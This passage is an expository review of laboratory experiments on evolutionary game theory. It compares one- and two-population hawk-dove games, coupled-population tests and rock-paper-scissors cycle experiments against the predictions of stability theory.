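When nobody can observe preferences, Tu and Juang again find that a stable outcome must be Nash in material payoffs. People who care only about material payoffs can sustain any strict Nash equilibrium, any Nash equilibrium that uses every strategy, and any Nash equilibrium that is the only one in its game. The used-car market's mixed equilibrium uses every strategy and is the game's only equilibrium. This kind of stability is weaker than Friedman's because it lets mutants who do as well as residents remain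 and assumes that people already play an equilibrium given their preferences. It therefore doesn't rule out the cycles that arise when buyers and sellers adjust their behaviour gradually.

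## Laboratory tests with one and two populations

When people in an experiment settle at a Nash equilibrium, stability need not be the reason, because the theory of rational play also predicts Nash equilibrium. A sharper test uses a game with several Nash equilibria, only some of which are stable. Hawk-dove suits this purpose because its mixed equilibrium is stable in one population but not in two, so experimenters can keep the payoffs fixed and change only whether players are matched within one population or between two.

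### Games played in rounds

Friedman's *Equilibrium in evolutionary games* (1996) reported 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players each. Payoffs and matching stayed the same within each run of 10 to 16 rounds. In some runs each player met one random opponent per round, and in others each earned the average payoff against all possible opponents.

Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, summarise more than 300 such runs. They call a population loosely settled if the number of people using a strategy typically stays within two of its median. By this standard, 98 per cent of runs had settled by their second half. About 79 per cent of the settled states were close to a Nash equilibrium, and 84 per cent of those were close to an evolutionary equilibrium. Play settled faster when players earned average payoffs and could see past choices.

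These figures are weaker evidence for stability than they seem. In a population of eight, two players are a quarter of the total. Many of the games also had only one Nash equilibrium, which was stable, so they could not distinguish convergence to a stable equilibrium from convergence to any Nash equilibrium. Coordination games could, and some runs of them stayed near the unstable mixed equilibrium, though Bouchez and Friedman think many of those runs were slowly moving away.

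Another game added a third strategy to hawk and dove. In its stable equilibrium everyone uses the new strategy, and its unstable equilibrium is a mixture of hawks and doves. Of 46 half-runs, 41 settled loosely, but only 8 of those settled at the stable equilibrium and none at the unstable one.

Friedman's experiments with two-population hawk-dove games gave the theory little support. Oprea and colleagues report that play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81 per cent of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent.

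Friedman also tested a version of the buyer-seller game with a Nash equilibrium where a quarter of buyers inspect and half of sellers are honest. In the first session, the first run of ten rounds seemed to spiral outwards, the second looped twice around the equilibrium, the third drifted weakly towards it, and the fourth seemed to spiral inwards. Compatibility allows all of these paths, and ten rounds are too few to tell which would have continued.

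### The same payoffs with two matching rules

Oprea and colleagues gave play more time to settle by letting players switch strategies whenever they liked during 120-second periods, while payoffs accumulated continuously. Two hawks earned 0 each and two doves 9 each, while a hawk who met a dove earned 15 and left the dove with 3. At the mixed equilibrium, two thirds of players are hawks and everyone averages 5. At a pure equilibrium, players in one population earn 15 and those in the other earn 3, so half the players have a strong reason to resist it.

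The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10. The computer divided each session into two fixed groups of equal size. For ten periods every player met all the others, and for another ten only the members of the other group. Half the sessions reversed this order. The instructions described both matching rules, but players never learned which one applied, and the screen gave no obvious clue. Every player began each period with a randomly assigned strategy.

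About half the players therefore started as hawks. In one population, the share of hawks reached two thirds within a few seconds and stayed close to that level. In two populations, it rose just as quickly to two thirds or slightly more, then declined as the groups separated. The table compares the predictions with estimates for the end of a period.

| | One population: predicted | Measured | Two populations: predicted | Measured |
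|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks among all players | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in hawk shares between groups | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With one population, the predicted gap is 21 points, which is the gap chance would produce between two groups of six. The measured gap stayed close to 21 points throughout the period, while the gap between two populations kept growing.

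The two-population result supports stability analysis because the groups left the mixed equilibrium for a very unequal alternative, even though the mixture was still a Nash equilibrium and gave everyone the same expected payoff. The same people could sustain the mixture in the one-population periods, where it is stable in theory. Since players didn't know which matching rule applied, they could hardly have changed their behaviour deliberately to suit it.

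The random starting strategies provide a second test. If one group starts with more than two thirds hawks and the other with fewer, every compatible process should turn the first group into hawks and the second into doves. In 19 periods, the random start favoured the group that had been more hawkish at the end of the previous period, and that group ended more hawkish again in 17 of them. In 20 periods the start favoured the other group, and the previously more hawkish group ended more hawkish again in only 9. The outcome therefore depended on both the starting point and memory, which the theory leaves out.

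Under the replicator dynamic, the group that starts with more hawks should end up playing hawk, even if both groups start with more than two thirds hawks or both start with fewer. Oprea and colleagues found no sign of this, though only 19 periods started that way.

Separation was less complete in the more dovish group, where one or two players typically remained hawks. Oprea and colleagues point out that these players had less to gain from conforming than doves in the other group did. A hawk gains 3 by becoming a dove when all opponents are hawks, while a dove gains 6 by becoming a hawk when all opponents are doves.

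### Meetings within and between groups

Benndorf and colleagues used the same payoffs to test their model of coupled populations, in which κ is the weight on meetings with the other population. The theory predicts that the mixed equilibrium is stable when κ is below one half and the pure equilibria are stable when κ is above two thirds. Between these values, one population should become all hawks while the other stays mixed. For example, if κ were 0.6 and the second population were all doves, only 60 per cent of the opponents they met would be hawks. Hawks would then earn more than doves in that population, so their share should rise to about a sixth.

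*Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations* (Martínez Martínez, 2016) describes the experiment in detail. Each of six sessions had two populations of 12 students. They played for 210 seconds at each of six values of κ, in varying order and with new groups each time. A player's choice applied to meetings with both populations. The table shows the gap in hawk shares during the last 60 seconds.

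| κ | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 points | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 83 points | 65, 37 and 31 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
| 0.8 | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in the other |
| 1 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

The switch occurs roughly where the theory predicts. In every session, the gap was wider at κ = 0.6 than at 0.4, and wider still at 0.8. But at 0.6 the gap averaged only 29 points. The share of hawks at the lower values of κ was also below the predicted 67 per cent, at 58 per cent.

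Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, attribute both discrepancies to noisy choice, which moves the mixed state towards an even split and weakens separation. The level of noise that best fits all the data, η ≈ 0.4 in the logit rule, implies a gap of about 28 points at κ = 0.6, close to the average, but also 64 per cent hawks in the mixed state. Noise strong enough to lower that figure to 58 per cent would prevent the populations from separating even at κ = 1, where the measured gap was 93 points. A single level of noise explains the weak separation better than it explains the shortage of hawks. Before their own experiment, Oprea and colleagues had suggested that risk aversion or a preference for equal payoffs might reduce the share of hawks, but they found no such reduction.

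Separation may also be weak because the predicted state attracts play only weakly near the threshold. The replicator eigenvalue closest to zero is −0.5 at κ = 0.6, −1.2 at 0.8 and −3 at 1, and the gap came closer to its predicted size as the attraction grew stronger. In a larger experiment with 48 coupled games, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) found that the results largely matched the theory, but play also settled further from the predicted state when its eigenvalues were smaller in absolute value.

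### Cycles around one equilibrium

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, compared games that share a Nash equilibrium but differ in whether it is stable. In the stable game, a win pays 60, 60 or 30 more than a tie, depending on the strategy, and a loss pays 12, 12 or 6 less. The unstable game swaps the sizes of these gains and losses. In both games, the only equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper a quarter and scissors half, which gives an average payoff of 48.

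Groups of eight students played for 180 seconds at a time, and each student earned the average payoff against the others. They could choose any mixture of the three strategies by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed what each mixture would currently earn. Depending on the treatment, their play changed immediately, moved slowly towards the chosen mixture, or changed only once every nine seconds.

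Average play over a whole period was close to equilibrium in both games. When strategy changes took effect immediately, the averages for rock, paper and scissors were 23, 27 and 50 per cent in the stable game and 25, 32 and 44 per cent in the unstable one. Play also cycled, which the averages do not show, and the cycles were larger in the unstable game. When the experimenters reversed the order in which the strategies beat one another, the cycles reversed too. The averages and payoffs in the unstable game also differed from equilibrium in the direction expected from best-response cycles.

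In the stable game, cycles usually became smaller over successive periods but, contrary to prediction, did not die out under continuous play. Even in later periods, average play remained about 0.1 from equilibrium in the space of strategy shares. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps large enough to overshoot. Random choices by a few players could also keep play away from equilibrium by repeatedly disturbing a path that would otherwise spiral inwards. In small groups, then, play may stay near a stable state without settling on it.

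Cason and colleagues found no consistent cycles in the stable game when players could change their choices only every nine seconds. They also describe an earlier experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy, in which groups of eight played three versions of rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds. In one version, a win paid only 0.1 and a loss cost 1, which makes the equilibrium unstable. Play was further from equilibrium in that version than in the other two, where the distance was about what random sampling would produce.

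Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, tried to change an equilibrium's stability with taxes and rewards. Thirty students, in six groups of five, played a game with five strategies and two Nash equilibria. One equilibrium was a cyclic mixture of three strategies, and the other was an even split between the remaining two. When the taxes and rewards made the first equilibrium unstable, play shifted towards the second and the cycles disappeared.

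This supports the theory, but less clearly than a change of matching rule does, because the taxes and rewards changed what players earned. Wang and colleagues compared theory and data mainly by looking at graphs. They also paid players 50 to 250 yuan according to the rank of their total scores, so a player could profit by lowering the others' scores.

### Rival explanations

People in small groups may give up some payoff now to influence what others do later. Bouchez and Friedman report that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was especially common in groups of two, and much rarer in sessions where groups always had more than six members. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), pairs who played the game in continuous time cooperated at very high rates.

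In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022), fixed pairs repeatedly played a hawk-dove game, choosing whether to yield or insist. Each player earned 500 if both yielded. If only one insisted, that player earned 600 and the other 200. Average play was close to the pure equilibria when players didn't know their partner's payoffs but could see what their own other choice would have earned. In other treatments, many pairs colluded by both yielding, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

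Collusion cannot explain the main result of Oprea and colleagues. Players who wanted to raise everyone's payoff would all have become doves, but the groups became more unequal. Players in a single population also did not seem to be trying mainly to outdo one another. If they had been, Schaffer's condition for finite populations implies 80 per cent hawks among twelve players with these payoffs, well above what either hawk-dove experiment found.

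Some players, however, seem to have had longer-term motives. Oprea and colleagues interpret the initial surge of hawks in two populations as a possible vendetta, in which each group tries to make the other give way. Theory predicts that the share of hawks will rise to two thirds, because hawks earn more until then, but it does not predict the further rise that sometimes followed. Martínez Martínez suggests that some members of the dovish population kept playing hawk to move the game towards the equilibrium that favoured them. At κ = 0.8, which population was more hawkish changed several times in some sessions. These motives slowed separation but usually did not prevent it.

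Separation may also have been incomplete because the periods were short. In the experiment of Oprea and colleagues, the gap was still growing by about 0.2 percentage points per second when play stopped. Benndorf and colleagues allowed 210 seconds and found an average gap of 93 points when all meetings were between populations. Their populations were also twice as large, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of time.

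Most of these experiments test learning, because no one leaves when their strategy does badly. *Selection in Contests* reports a recent experiment that adds selection pressure to a contest for a prize. Players under this pressure survived longer and earned more per round than players without it, who behaved more erratically and competed too hard.
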